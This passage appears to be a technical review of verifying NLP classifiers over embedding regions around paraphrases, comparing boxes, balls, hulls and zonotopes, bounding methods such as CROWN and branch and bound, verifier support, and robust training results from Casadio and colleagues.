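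In the same example, the cube of half-width 0.05 contains a new perturbation 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.018% for a box of equal average volume. The box does worse because its position and size, unlike the cube's, depend on the random extremes of seven samples. But if the perturbations spread four times as far along 15 of the coordinates as along the other 15, the cube's chance drops to 0.003% at the same average volume, while the box's stays at 0.018%. A box is therefore better than a cube only if rewording moves embeddings much more along some axes than others.

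### Why a hull contains almost nothing new

The chance that a convex hull contains a new point follows from an identity that Bradley Efron published in 1965. A new point lies outside the hull of $n$ points exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all $n+1$. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) explains that the probability of falling outside is therefore the expected number of corners among $n+1$ points, divided by $n+1$. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) notes that the identity holds for any probability distribution.

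Eight points in general position in 30 dimensions are all corners of their convex hull. The eighth therefore lies outside the hull of the other seven with probability $8/8 = 1$, so that hull has zero chance of containing a new paraphrase. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for any data set with fewer points than dimensions and calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" in that case.

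Casadio and colleagues, however, write in the ANTONIO paper that a hull around several sentences has "a good chance of capturing new, yet unseen sentences". They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing, and in two dimensions the claim is reasonable. If eight points are placed uniformly at random in a triangle, an average of 5.2 are corners of their convex hull, so the hull of seven contains the eighth 35% of the time.

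Having more points than dimensions does not ensure that a hull contains most new samples. According to a result in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), points drawn uniformly at random from a ball are almost certainly all corners of their hull if their number grows only in proportion to the dimension. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) concludes that the number of points must grow at least exponentially with the dimension for a hull to contain nearly all new samples. In measurements from *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), the hull of the whole training set contained almost all test samples in two, four and eight dimensions, but only about half in 16.

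A padded hull can contain new paraphrases, but the probability that it contains a given one depends on the width of the padding, so this probability can't be calculated from the number of samples alone.

### Checking the box formula on held-out prompts

Kezins and colleagues built one rotated box from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested it on 100 others. The box contained 83% of the new prompts for their GPT-2 classifier and 23% for their Llama classifier. If the coordinates were independent, the formula would give 86% for GPT-2, assuming they used the smallest version, which has 768 coordinates, and 44% for Llama, which has 4,096.

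The GPT-2 result agrees with the formula within the error expected from 100 prompts, but the Llama result is much lower. The larger number of coordinates explains part of the drop. The rotation probably explains some of the rest, because it is fitted to the 9,900 prompts that define the box. Fitting 4,096 directions to those prompts can produce some along which they happen to vary unusually little. The box is narrow in those directions, so new prompts are likely to fall outside it. Kezins and colleagues attribute the drop to how widely the larger model scatters harmful prompts, but scatter alone cannot explain it, because widely scattered points also make the box wider.

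### Measured coverage around single sentences

For their per-sentence regions, Casadio and colleagues measured coverage on sets of newly generated perturbations:

| Data and region | Target sentences inside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 2,821 of 144,500 | 1.95% |
| Robot, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 55,592 of 144,500 | 38.47% |
| Robot, word-level boxes | 68,882 of 144,500 | 47.67% |
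| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 10 of 11,209 | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 3,194 of 11,209 | 28.49% |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | 3,222 of 11,209 | 28.74% |

Volume predicts coverage poorly in these comparisons. On the robot data, the word-level boxes cover 9 percentage points more than cubes of about the same average volume. A single box around nearly the whole robot class has almost $10^{20}$ times the average volume of a word-level box but covers only 3 points more than the word-level boxes together. On the medical data, the average volume of the Polyjuice boxes is 201 times larger than that of the cubes, but they contain only 28 more sentences.

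The target set for the robot figures consists of typing errors and rule-based word changes, with no full rewordings, so these figures are not about paraphrases in the usual sense. The medical target set includes some Polyjuice sentences, but typing errors and word changes may make up most of it. Its total of 11,209 is far below the 47,472 that the described procedure would produce by applying 12 kinds of perturbation four times to each of 989 titles. If each of the 11 character and word rules produced one version of each title, they would account for 10,879 of the total, leaving only 330 Polyjuice sentences.

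### Do the target sets include the sentences that built the boxes?

A box contains every sentence used to build it, so coverage is partly automatic if those sentences are also in the target set. The medical counts rule out complete overlap. Each cube of half-width 0.005 has an original title at its centre, so if the target set included the originals, these cubes would contain at least 989 target sentences instead of 10. The target set also can't include all the Polyjuice sentences used to build the boxes, because there should be about 4,945 of them, five per title, and the boxes contain only 3,222 target sentences.

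The robot counts are more worrying. Casadio and colleagues describe applying 11 rules four times each, which would give 44 target sentences per question, but the 144,500 sentences come to exactly 50 for each of 2,890 questions. The extra six could be the six word-level versions used to build each box, although ten rules applied five times each would also give 50.

If the target set does include the sentences used to build the word-level boxes, 17,340 of the 68,882 sentences inside those boxes are there because the boxes were built from them. The boxes then cover 40.5% of the other 127,160 sentences. If the cubes contain 38.5% of the sentences used to build the boxes, which is their average rate, they also cover 38.5% of the others, and the boxes' advantage shrinks from 9 points to 2. The true advantage would probably be somewhat larger than 2 points. Word-level changes tend to stay close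 to the original, so the cubes probably contain more than 38.5% of the sentences used to build the boxes and less than 38.5% of the others.

Repeated sentences could also inflate coverage. Three of the word rules only alter a verb. In a short question with one verb, applying one of these rules four times is likely to produce the same sentence each time, and that sentence also helped to build the box. If this always happened, 12 of the 44 target sentences per question would be copies. With the six possible building sentences, 18 of the 50 would automatically be inside the word-level box, and coverage of the remaining 32 would be only about 18%.

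### Why measured coverage is so much higher than 0.018%

The formula gives the chance that a new perturbation falls in its own sentence's box, whereas the coverage measure counts a sentence if it falls in any box. This difference matters especially for the robot data, where thousands of questions mean nearly the same thing, so their boxes are likely to overlap. If a new sentence had an independent 0.018% chance of falling in each of 2,890 boxes, it would fall in at least one of them 40% of the time. The example is unrealistic because most boxes surround distant sentences, but it shows that coverage can be high even when the chance for each box is tiny. The medical titles are more varied, so fewer of their boxes should overlap, which may partly explain their lower coverage.

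Correlated coordinates also narrow the gap. For a sentence's own box to contain 47.67% of its new perturbations, the 30 coordinates would have to behave like only 2.6 independent ones. This seems low for full rewordings, because changing a single phrase in Bedratyuk's template sentences spread the embeddings over 10 to 12 dimensions, for which the formula gives 3% to 6%. A figure of 2.6 is more plausible for typing errors, especially if many of the target sentences are copies.

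The published data do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither do the later experiments with Vicuna, in which Casadio and colleagues count the perturbations that lie inside verified boxes. The target sets contain 44,013 robot sentences and 15,530 medical ones, exactly the numbers of perturbations they generated to build the boxes. If these are the same sentences, each one automatically lies in the box it was used to build, and coverage will be close to the fraction of boxes verified unless many boxes overlap. The two figures were close on the medical data, where coverage was 70.05% with 70.61% of the boxes verified and, with a different encoder, 20.17% with 20.19% verified.

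A cleaner test would remove duplicates, leave out one perturbation of each sentence, build the sentence's box from the others, and check whether the box contains the one left out. For 2,890 robot questions with seven points left to build each box, the expected number of successes per run is about 0.5 with 30 independent coordinates and about 160 with ten.

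## Computing output bounds over each shape

A proof requires a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole region. The head's first layer is linear, so its outputs can be bounded exactly over every shape described so far. The bounds loosen at the ReLUs that follow, by an amount that depends on the method.

### The minimum of a linear function

Each unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x+b$ and passes the result to a ReLU. The minimum of $w\cdot x$ has a short formula for each shape:

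$$\begin{aligned}
\text{box with centre } m \text{ and half-widths } h_j:\quad & w\cdot m-\textstyle\sum_j |w_j|\,h_j\\
\text{ball with centre } c \text{ and radius } r:\quad & w\cdot c-r\,\|w\|_2\\
\text{convex hull of } x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(q)}:\quad & \min_i\, w\cdot x^{(i)}\\
\text{zonotope with centre } c \text{ and segments } g_k:\quad & w\cdot c-\textstyle\sum_k |w\cdot g_k|
\end{aligned}$$

In a box, every coordinate varies independently, so the minimum of a linear function with weights $w$ uses the lower limit where $w_j$ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. In a ball, the value falls fastest in the direction opposite to $w$, and a step of length $r$ from the center in that direction lowers it by $r\|w\|_2$. A point in a hull is a weighted average of the corners, so its value can't be lower than the smallest value at a corner. A zonotope works like a box, but the coefficients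 of its segments vary independently instead of the coordinates. The maximum uses the opposite limits in a box or zonotope, a step in the direction of $w$ in a ball, and the largest value at a corner in a hull.

The bounds for the other shapes follow from these. The minimum of $w\cdot x$ over an ellipsoid $\{c+Lu:\|u\|_2\le1\}$ is $w\cdot c-\|L^{\top}w\|_2$. Padding a hull by $\eta$ lowers its minimum by $\eta\sum_j|w_j|$. The overlap of two boxes has no such formula, but the larger of the two boxes' minima is a valid lower bound, and a linear program gives the exact minimum.

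In the four-point example, with embeddings at $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, the formulas give these ranges:

| Region | Range of $x-y$ | Range of $x+y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | −1 to 1 | 0 to 7 |
| Rotated box | −1 to 1 | 0 to 7 |
| Parallelotope from the original | −1 to 1 | 0 to 14 |
| Smallest ball | −3.57 to 3.57 | 0 to 7.14 |
| Ordinary box | −4 to 4 | 0 to 8 |

The rotated box, for instance, has its centre at $(1.75,1.75)$ and the segments $(1.75,1.75)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$. For $w=(1,-1)$, the centre contributes 0, the first segment 0 and the second 1, so the minimum is $-1$. This box is as wide as the hull across the diagonal but twice as long along it, so whether it is a good substitute depends on the directions of the head's weight vectors.

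The guardrail classifiers of Kezins and colleagues need only this computation, because their head is one linear unit followed by a sigmoid, an increasing function that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. The lowest score over a box therefore occurs where the linear unit's output is lowest, and one pass over the coordinates is enough to answer the query exactly. The same argument works for the other shapes.

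A head with a hidden layer is harder to bound because each unit reaches its limits at a different vector. Over the ordinary box, $x-y$ reaches 4 at $(4,0)$ and $y-x$ reaches 4 at $(0,4)$. A list of each unit's limits doesn't show that both can't equal 4 at the same vector.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation keeps only that list. It has three steps:

1. Compute the lower limit $l_i$ and upper limit $u_i$ of each first-layer unit over the region.
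2. Apply the ReLU to both limits, which gives an output between $\max(l_i,0)$ and $\max(u_i,0)$.
3. To bound the margin from below, use the lower limit of every unit with a positive weight in the margin and the upper limit of every unit with a negative one.

Take a head with two hidden units and the score

$$s(x,y)=3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x),$$

where a positive score means the right class. One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the score equals $3-|x-y|$. All four embeddings pass, with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2.

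Over the ordinary box, both units range from $-4$ to 4, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 4. This gives a lower bound of $3-4-4=-5$, while the true minimum is $-1$. Over the hull, each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the lower bound is $3-1-1=1$, while the true minimum is 2. The hull's bound is also loose, but it is positive, so even this crude method proves the property.

Interval propagation replaces the input region with a box around the first layer's outputs, so the region's original shape affects the result only through the first-layer bounds. Casadio and colleagues note that interval methods are fast but too loose to certify anything useful in networks with more than about ten layers. Looseness is less of a problem for a head with one hidden layer, because it can arise in only one place.

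### Linear relaxation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) track how each unit depends on the input. They replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above.

If $l_i\ge0$, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if $u_i\le0$, it returns zero. In both cases it is already linear over the region and needs no approximation. The remaining ReLUs are undecided (the literature says "unstable"), and they satisfy

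$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for } l\le z\le u,$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range.

To bound the margin from below, the method uses the lower line for every unit with a positive weight and the upper line for every unit with a negative one. It then substitutes $w\cdot x+b$ for each $z$ and collects the terms, which leaves a linear function of the input. Finally, it minimises this function over the region with the same formulas as before. The region's shape therefore affects both the first-layer limits and this final minimisation.

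In the example, the range of both units is symmetric, from $-u$ to $u$, so the upper line is $(z+u)/2$. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

$$s\;\ge\;3-\frac{x-y+u}{2}-\frac{y-x+u}{2}\;=\;3-u .$$

The terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel, because the method knows that one unit rises exactly as the other falls.

| Region | Interval propagation | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1 | 2 | 2 |
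| Rotated box | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest ball | −4.14 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Ordinary box | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The shape and the bounding method are separate sources of imprecision. Linear relaxation adds no error here, but the ordinary box still fails because it contains misclassified vectors such as $(4,0)$, so no method can verify it. Interval propagation underestimates the minimum over every shape, but its bounds are still high enough to verify the hull and the rotated box. A looser method can fail to verify a region even when it contains no counterexample.

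Linear relaxation is not always exact. Its lower line depends on the slope $\alpha$, which CROWN usually sets to 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the score is $0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ and $x-y$ ranges from $-1$ to 2. CROWN's rule gives the first ReLU a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, so the lower bound is $0.5+(x-y)$, which falls to $-0.5$, although the true minimum is 0.5. If both ReLUs have the same slope, their terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. α-CROWN finds such slopes by adjusting them step by step to raise the bound.

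### Zonotope propagation

Zonotope methods push the whole region forward through the network as a centre plus segments with coefficients $\lambda_k$. A linear layer maps the centre and each segment separately, with no loss. At an undecided ReLU, the method replaces the output with a slanted strip:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\frac{u}{u-l}\,z+\mu+\mu\,\lambda_{\text{new}},\qquad \mu=\frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)} .$$

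Each undecided ReLU adds one new coefficient, which stands for the unknown position within the strip.

For the rotated box, $x-y$ equals the coefficient $\lambda_2$ of the segment across the diagonal. The two ReLUs become $0.5\lambda_2+0.25+0.25\lambda_3$ and $-0.5\lambda_2+0.25+0.25\lambda_4$. $\lambda_2$ cancels in their sum, so the score lies between 2 and 3, and its lower bound again equals the true minimum.

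Regions that are not zonotopes are harder to handle. Enclosing the smallest ball in an axis-aligned box widens the range of $x-y$ to ±5.05 and lowers the bound from $-0.57$ to $-2.05$. Bonaert's extended zonotopes avoid this step by representing the ball itself. The triangle isn't a zonotope either, but the parallelotope around it gives the same bound of 2 because $x-y$ has the same range over both shapes.

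A star set is a zonotope whose coefficients must also satisfy linear constraints. It can represent a convex hull exactly, with the hull's weights as coefficients and the limit on their sum as a constraint, but finding the minimum over a star set generally requires solving a linear program instead of computing a sum of absolute values.

### Branch and bound

Casadio and colleagues describe how a verifier usually divides the problem when its bounds are inconclusive. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound, and stops if the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is not. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU and makes two copies of the problem, one in which the ReLU's input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero, so that the ReLU is linear in each. It then repeats the process on each copy. If a copy has no undecided ReLUs left and its bounds are still inconclusive, a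 linear program is used to decide it.

A small example needs three final pieces. Let the region be the square where $x$ and $y$ both range from $-1$ to 1, and let the score be

$$2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

Its true minimum is 0.5, but interval propagation gives $-1.5$ and linear relaxation $-0.5$. Splitting on the sign of $x+y$ has the following effect:

- Where $x+y\le0$, the first ReLU is zero. The second is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5 and this half is finished.
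- Where $x+y\ge0$, the first ReLU equals $x+y$, but the relaxation of the second still allows a score of $-0.5$. A second split is necessary. If $x-y\ge0$, the score is $2.5-2x$, and if $x-y\le0$, it is $2.5-x-y$. Both are at least 0.5.

Another option is a multi-neuron relaxation, which bounds several ReLUs jointly. In this example, it can include the constraint that the two outputs add up to at most 2. ERAN includes one such method, PRIMA.

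Verifiers can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, describes how the program computes a linear lower bound over a box, cuts the box into smaller boxes if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. Smaller boxes have narrower ranges, so the lines fit the ReLUs more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

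The choice of axes also matters when the verifier splits the region. For the score $1.5-|x-y|$, interval propagation over the rotated box gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. One cut along the diagonal makes both ReLUs linear on each side and raises the bound to the true minimum, 0.5. If the verifier can cut only parallel to the $x$ and $y$ axes, $x-y$ still takes both signs in every small box on the diagonal, so neither ReLU is linear there.

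When a hull is written in terms of weights and one weight's range is cut, the limit on their sum can also narrow the ranges of the others. For example, if one of the six free weights of a seven-point hull is at least 0.5, the other five can be at most 0.5, which makes that piece 32 times smaller than the cut alone would. *Clip-and-Verify* automates this kind of reduction by removing parts of the input region that are irrelevant or already verified.

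### Counting the operations

The baseline head's first layer has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, so it has $30\times128=3{,}840$ weights. To bound the layer's outputs over a box, a verifier multiplies the weights by the box's centre and their absolute values by its half-widths, which takes 7,680 multiplications. For a convex hull, it multiplies the weights by every corner, which takes 3,840 multiplications per corner.

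| Region | First-layer multiplications per region |
|---|---|
| Ball | 3,968 |
| Ordinary box, or rotated box with shared axes | 7,680 |
| Hull or parallelotope of 7 points | 26,880 |
| Hull of 17 points | 65,280 |

The ball needs the fewest multiplications because the length $\|w\|_2$ of each unit's weight vector is the same for every region. A program computes the 128 lengths once, then for each region multiplies the weights by the centre and the 128 lengths by the radius. The rotated box also needs a one-off calculation, about 115,000 multiplications to build the rotation into the first layer.

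The hull of seven points takes 3.5 times as many multiplications as the box. For all 3,400 robot regions, the hulls take 91 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Linear relaxation adds 3,840 per region to carry the 128 hidden units' coefficients back to the input, plus a few hundred for the rest. The amount of computation in one pass is therefore no reason to prefer a box to a hull around a single sentence.

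Branch and bound can reverse the comparison. Once a program has replaced the 30 coordinates with six weights, the matrix of the new first layer has only $6\times128=768$ entries, and bounding the layer over a box of weights takes 1,536 multiplications instead of 7,680. Setting up the layer takes 26,880 multiplications, so the replacement reduces the total once there are at least five sub-boxes.

### Why undecided ReLUs dominate the cost

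A complete verifier may have to consider both the active and inactive cases of every undecided ReLU, which gives up to $2^k$ combinations for $k$ undecided ReLUs. This maximum halves for each ReLU that the first-layer bounds show to be always active or always inactive.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around this fact. It converts logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer, so that finding a counterexample is equivalent to satisfying the formula. A fast method for every head of this kind would therefore also solve a famously hard problem in logic. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. It can do this by replacing a unit that always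 passes on its input $z$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)+t$. Both new ReLUs are undecided if $t$ lies inside the range of $z$.

A unit is more likely to be undecided when the region is wide in the direction of the unit's weights, because a wider range is more likely to include zero. The table compares the shapes using the earlier example of seven normally scattered perturbations, whose boxes have an average volume of $10^{-30}$. It gives the typical range of $w\cdot x$ for a unit with random weights, divided by the length of $w$. It also estimates how many of the 128 units are undecided, assuming no biases and a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate across the whole data set. The value of 0.1 is roughly consistent with the measured box around the training set, since a few thousand normal samples span about seven standard deviations.

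| Region | Typical range | Undecided units out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.10 | 49 |
| Smallest ball | 0.38 | 121 |
| Ordinary box | 0.44 | 124 |
| Ball centred on the original | 0.47 | 126 |

The hull's output range is much narrower because it is the spread of seven samples in one direction, whereas the box's range is the sum of the spreads in all 30 coordinates, each multiplied by the size of its weight. The centred ball has a few million times the volume of the box, but its range is only about 8% wider. Volume is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of verification, as it is to coverage. The exact counts are only illustrative, because training changes the weights and real perturbations are correlated, which can narrow or widen the box's ranges relative to the hull's.

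The number of dimensions also limits the work. Each undecided unit in the first layer divides the region along a flat surface, and $k$ such surfaces cut a $d$-dimensional region into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{k}{i}$ pieces. For the hull, with 49 undecided units and six dimensions, the maximum is about 16 million pieces, far fewer than the $2^{49}$ (about 560 trillion) combinations of signs. For the box, with 124 undecided units in 30 dimensions, it is about $8\times10^{28}$. These are worst cases. Branch and bound discards most pieces in large groups, as it did with half of the square above, and can finish long before deciding every unit.

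Undecided units also determine how loose the relaxation is. At $z=0$, the upper line lies $-lu/(u-l)$ above the ReLU, which is half of $u$ for a symmetric range. If a region is small enough that most units are already decided, halving its widths roughly halves both the number of undecided units and the error at each one, so the total error falls by about a factor of four. A modest reduction in width can therefore turn a failed proof into one that needs no branching. Ladner and colleagues report that a baseline without branching proved 161 of the 418 *safeNLP* paraphrase boxes that α,β-CROWN proved. Many of these boxes are therefore still too wide for a single pass.

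### Which verifiers accept which shapes

A formula for a shape is useful only if the verifier accepts it as input. Casadio and colleagues used the verifiers ERAN and Marabou, neither of which took part in the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN won that competition, and CORA, which propagates zonotopes, came sixth.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes the inputs of α,β-CROWN as a function, a hyper-rectangle, a polytope (a region with flat faces) that should contain the outputs, and a time limit. The tutorial also specifies a hyper-rectangle. The verifier computes linear bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which accepts more shapes. In the library's *Quick Start*, the user declares a region by choosing a norm and a radius. The infinity norm gives a cube, and the Euclidean norm gives a ball. The library's index also lists a general perturbation class with a method named "concretize".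 This method minimises a linear function over the region, so a programmer could add a convex hull by writing a class that finds the function's smallest value among the hull's corners.

| Verifier | Box | Zonotope or rotated box | Ball | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | yes | yes, with its zonotope-based analyses | inside a larger box | inside a larger zonotope |
| Marabou | yes | yes, as linear constraints | inside a larger polytope | yes, as linear constraints |
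| CORA | yes | yes | inside a larger zonotope | inside a larger zonotope |
| α,β-CROWN | yes | with an added linear layer | inside a larger box | with an added linear layer and an output condition |
| auto_LiRPA alone | yes | with an added linear layer | yes | with a custom class |

In 30 dimensions, enclosing a ball in a box makes the range of a unit with random weights about 4.4 times wider, because $r\sum_j|w_j|$ replaces $r\|w\|_2$. The library avoids this widening, but on its own it only computes bounds and doesn't search by branching. A complete proof over a ball therefore requires extra code, for example to discard sub-boxes that lie entirely outside the ball.

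Several other entrants in the 2026 competition work with shapes besides boxes. PyRAT, which came third, propagates zonotopes. NNV, nnenum and n2v use star sets, which fit a paraphrase hull better than the internal representation of any verifier in the table except Marabou.

Until recently, the competition's query format was also an obstacle. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of the format, VNN-LIB, could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, such as a limit on the sum of a hull's weights. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt and colleagues, 2026) defines a more expressive successor that also handles nonlinear operations, so a query could in principle state the quadratic condition for a ball. Every benchmark in the competition's main track had a version in the new format, but the verifiers fell back to the old one when they reached a construct they did not support. There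 may therefore still be no verifier that can answer a query that is valid in the new format.

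## Training on the regions and counting how many are verified

The verified fraction depends on the head as well as the region, so researchers can raise it by training the head differently. Ordinary training rewards the right label only at the embeddings of the training sentences, while robust training also rewards it at other vectors from the regions.

### Searching each box for its worst vector

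Casadio and colleagues adapt projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking a network while training it. For each box, the program starts from a vector inside and takes small steps that increase the head's error:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_S\big[\,x_t+\gamma\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t,c)\big)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the head classifies $x$ when the right label is $c$. The sign function keeps only whether each coordinate should rise or fall, $\gamma$ sets the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The projection moves a vector that has left the region $S$ to the nearest vector inside it. In a box, it replaces every coordinate that has passed a limit with that limit. After the last step, the training algorithm adjusts the head's weights to label the final vector correctly.

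In the standard method, the step size $\gamma$ is a single number, which suits a cube. Casadio and colleagues use a separate step size for each coordinate because the widths of a paraphrase box can differ greatly. The rotated box in the four-point example is 4.95 wide along the diagonal and 1.41 across it. With a step of 0.5 in both directions, the search needs ten steps to cross the box along the diagonal and three to cross it the other way. If each step is a tenth of the width in its direction, the search needs ten steps either way. In 30 dimensions, a single step size could be so large that narrow coordinates jump from one limit to the other, or so small that wide ones hardly move.

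The shape of the region also affects what the head learns, and training in a loose region can make the head less accurate. With the score $3-|x-y|$ again, a search that starts at the embedding $(4,3)$ in the ordinary box lowers $y$ until it reaches the empty corner $(4,0)$, where the score is $-1$. Training then pushes the head to accept $(4,0)$, and probably also the negative sentence nearby at $(3.5,0.5)$. In the rotated box, the score never falls below 2, so the search finds no error to correct.

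With a different projection, the same method would work in a ball or a convex hull. A vector outside a ball moves straight towards the centre until it reaches the surface. For a hull, the program can search over the weights on the sentences, keeping each weight non-negative and their sum equal to 1. Casadio and colleagues trained only in boxes and cubes.

They compare PGD with data augmentation, which adds perturbed sentences to the training set before ordinary training. For each positive sentence, they add five character-level, six word-level or five Polyjuice versions. Augmentation trains the head on the points used to build a box but not on the space between them.

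### Results for the baseline head

The table gives the percentage of regions that each verifier proved for the baseline head, which had no robust training (Casadio and colleagues). A dash means they report no result.

| Region | Robot, ERAN | Robot, Marabou | Medical, ERAN | Medical, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | 88.67 | – | 97.86 | – |
| Cubes of half-width 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
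| Word-level boxes | 1.80 | 11.69 | – | – |
| Polyjuice boxes | – | – | 50.09 | 61.57 |
| Character-level boxes, all five rules | 0.87 | 4.88 | 39.71 | 64.03 |
| Deleted characters only | 1.62 | 4.35 | 39.62 | 64.15 |
| Inserted characters only | 2.63 | 9.72 | 44.66 | 64.65 |
| Doubled characters only | 1.66 | 9.46 | 48.71 | 66.83 |
| Replaced characters only | 0.94 | 5.65 | 37.49 | 64.75 |
| Swapped characters only | 2.07 | 8.07 | 42.60 | 64.36 |

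With either verifier, every kind of paraphrase box has a higher verified fraction than the larger cubes. The medical fractions are far higher than the robot ones, probably because many negative robot questions were written to resemble positive ones, so the head's decision boundary passes close to the positive sentences.

The fraction of small cubes verified is close to the maximum possible. The baseline head recognises about 91% of the positive robot questions in the test set, and a cube can't be verified if the head mislabels its centre. The larger cubes have the same centres, so about 87% of them have a correctly labelled centre but are not verified. Either they extend far enough to include points the head mislabels, or the verifier stopped without reaching a result.

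A word-level box can also fail verification because the head mislabels a sentence inside it. Each box contains seven sentences, and the baseline head misclassifies 28% of perturbed positive questions. If its errors were independent, it would label all seven correctly only 10% of the time, which is close to the 11.69% of boxes that Marabou verified. The head may well do better than 10%, because errors probably cluster on difficult questions and the 28% includes full rewordings. Still, mislabelled sentences could account for many of the failures, and changing the shape of the region would not fix those.

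### Training inside the regions

The next two tables show how training changed the verified fractions. All figures are percentages.

| Training, robot data | Test accuracy | Cubes of half-width 0.05, Marabou | Character-level boxes, Marabou | Word-level boxes, Marabou | Word-level boxes, ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57 | 1.79 | 4.88 | 11.69 | 1.80 |
| Character augmentation | 93.20 | 0.72 | 8.49 | 13.90 | 0.24 |
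| Word augmentation | 94.59 | 0.24 | 3.87 | 11.30 | 0.24 |
| PGD in cubes of half-width 0.05 | 92.24 | 18.46 | 21.99 | 41.93 | 10.16 |
| PGD in character-level boxes | 92.51 | 7.37 | 30.41 | 41.93 | 8.97 |
| PGD in word-level boxes | 92.37 | 12.17 | 25.82 | 45.12 | 10.75 |

| Training, medical data | Test accuracy | Cubes of half-width 0.05, Marabou | Character-level boxes, Marabou | Polyjuice boxes, Marabou | Polyjuice boxes, ERAN |
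|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49 | 37.96 | 64.03 | 61.57 | 50.09 |
| Character augmentation | 93.46 | 1.14 | 37.05 | 49.65 | 26.97 |
| Polyjuice augmentation | 93.19 | 5.77 | 39.00 | 38.22 | 28.59 |
| PGD in cubes of half-width 0.05 | 95.04 | 62.57 | 79.32 | 66.22 | 59.76 |
| PGD in character-level boxes | 95.09 | 51.70 | 77.59 | 76.58 | 55.44 |
| PGD in Polyjuice boxes | 93.49 | 57.45 | 81.94 | 82.24 | 57.36 |

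Among the paraphrase boxes, those for doubled characters had the highest verified fractions. Marabou proved 45.87% of them on the robot data after training in character-level boxes, and 83.48% on the medical data after training in Polyjuice boxes.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that augmentation lowers the verified fraction, which is true of most of their results but not all of those on the robot data with Marabou. There, character augmentation raised the fraction for all seven kinds of paraphrase box, and word augmentation raised it for replaced characters, though only from 5.65% to 5.71%.

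With ERAN, character augmentation lowered the verified fraction for the same seven kinds of box. The heads and regions are the same, so augmentation must have made the head correct on more boxes while making its outputs harder to bound, possibly because the added sentences lengthened training and produced larger weights, which make a head's scores change more steeply between sentences. On the medical data, the head with character augmentation reached 99.08% training accuracy, but the verified fraction for cubes fell from 37.96% to 1.14%.

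PGD training also leaves a gap between the verifiers' results. After PGD training in word-level boxes, Marabou proved 45.12% of the boxes and ERAN only 10.75%. PGD raises the lowest score that the search can find, but it does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Training on the bounds themselves, as Huang and colleagues did for word-level hulls, targets this gap directly.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that robust training works mainly because it uses knowledge of the paraphrase regions. Their robot results support this only weakly. Training in plain cubes raised the verified fraction for word-level boxes from 11.69% to 41.93%, and training in the boxes themselves added only 3.19 points, so cubes gave about 90% of the gain. They don't report how much the fractions vary between training runs, so the last three points may be partly chance.

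The Polyjuice results support the conclusion better, because training in those boxes gave 82.24% and training in cubes only 66.22%. But the Polyjuice boxes have 201 times the average volume of the cubes, so the higher figure may only mean that the search reached further. Training in cubes of half-width 0.06, which match the average volume of the Polyjuice boxes, would help separate the effect of size from that of shape. With ERAN, the cube-trained head did slightly better on the Polyjuice boxes than the head trained in them, so the order also depends on the verifier.

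The head that reached 45.12% on the word-level boxes was trained on those same boxes. The proofs are valid, but the figure doesn't estimate how many boxes around new questions would be verified. Estimating that would require building and verifying boxes around sentences kept out of training.

### Larger boxes and other encoders

Each box that pools all three levels of perturbation surrounds up to 17 sentences. With Sentence-BERT, Marabou verified 2.56% of the filtered robot boxes for the baseline head and 21.89% after training. On the medical data, the fraction rose from 58.71% to 73.47%.

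The robot fraction after training is less than half the 45.12% for word-level boxes. A box that gains points can only grow, so it keeps any counterexample it already contained. Adding the Vicuna rewordings also brings in the sentences that annotators most often judged to have lost their label.

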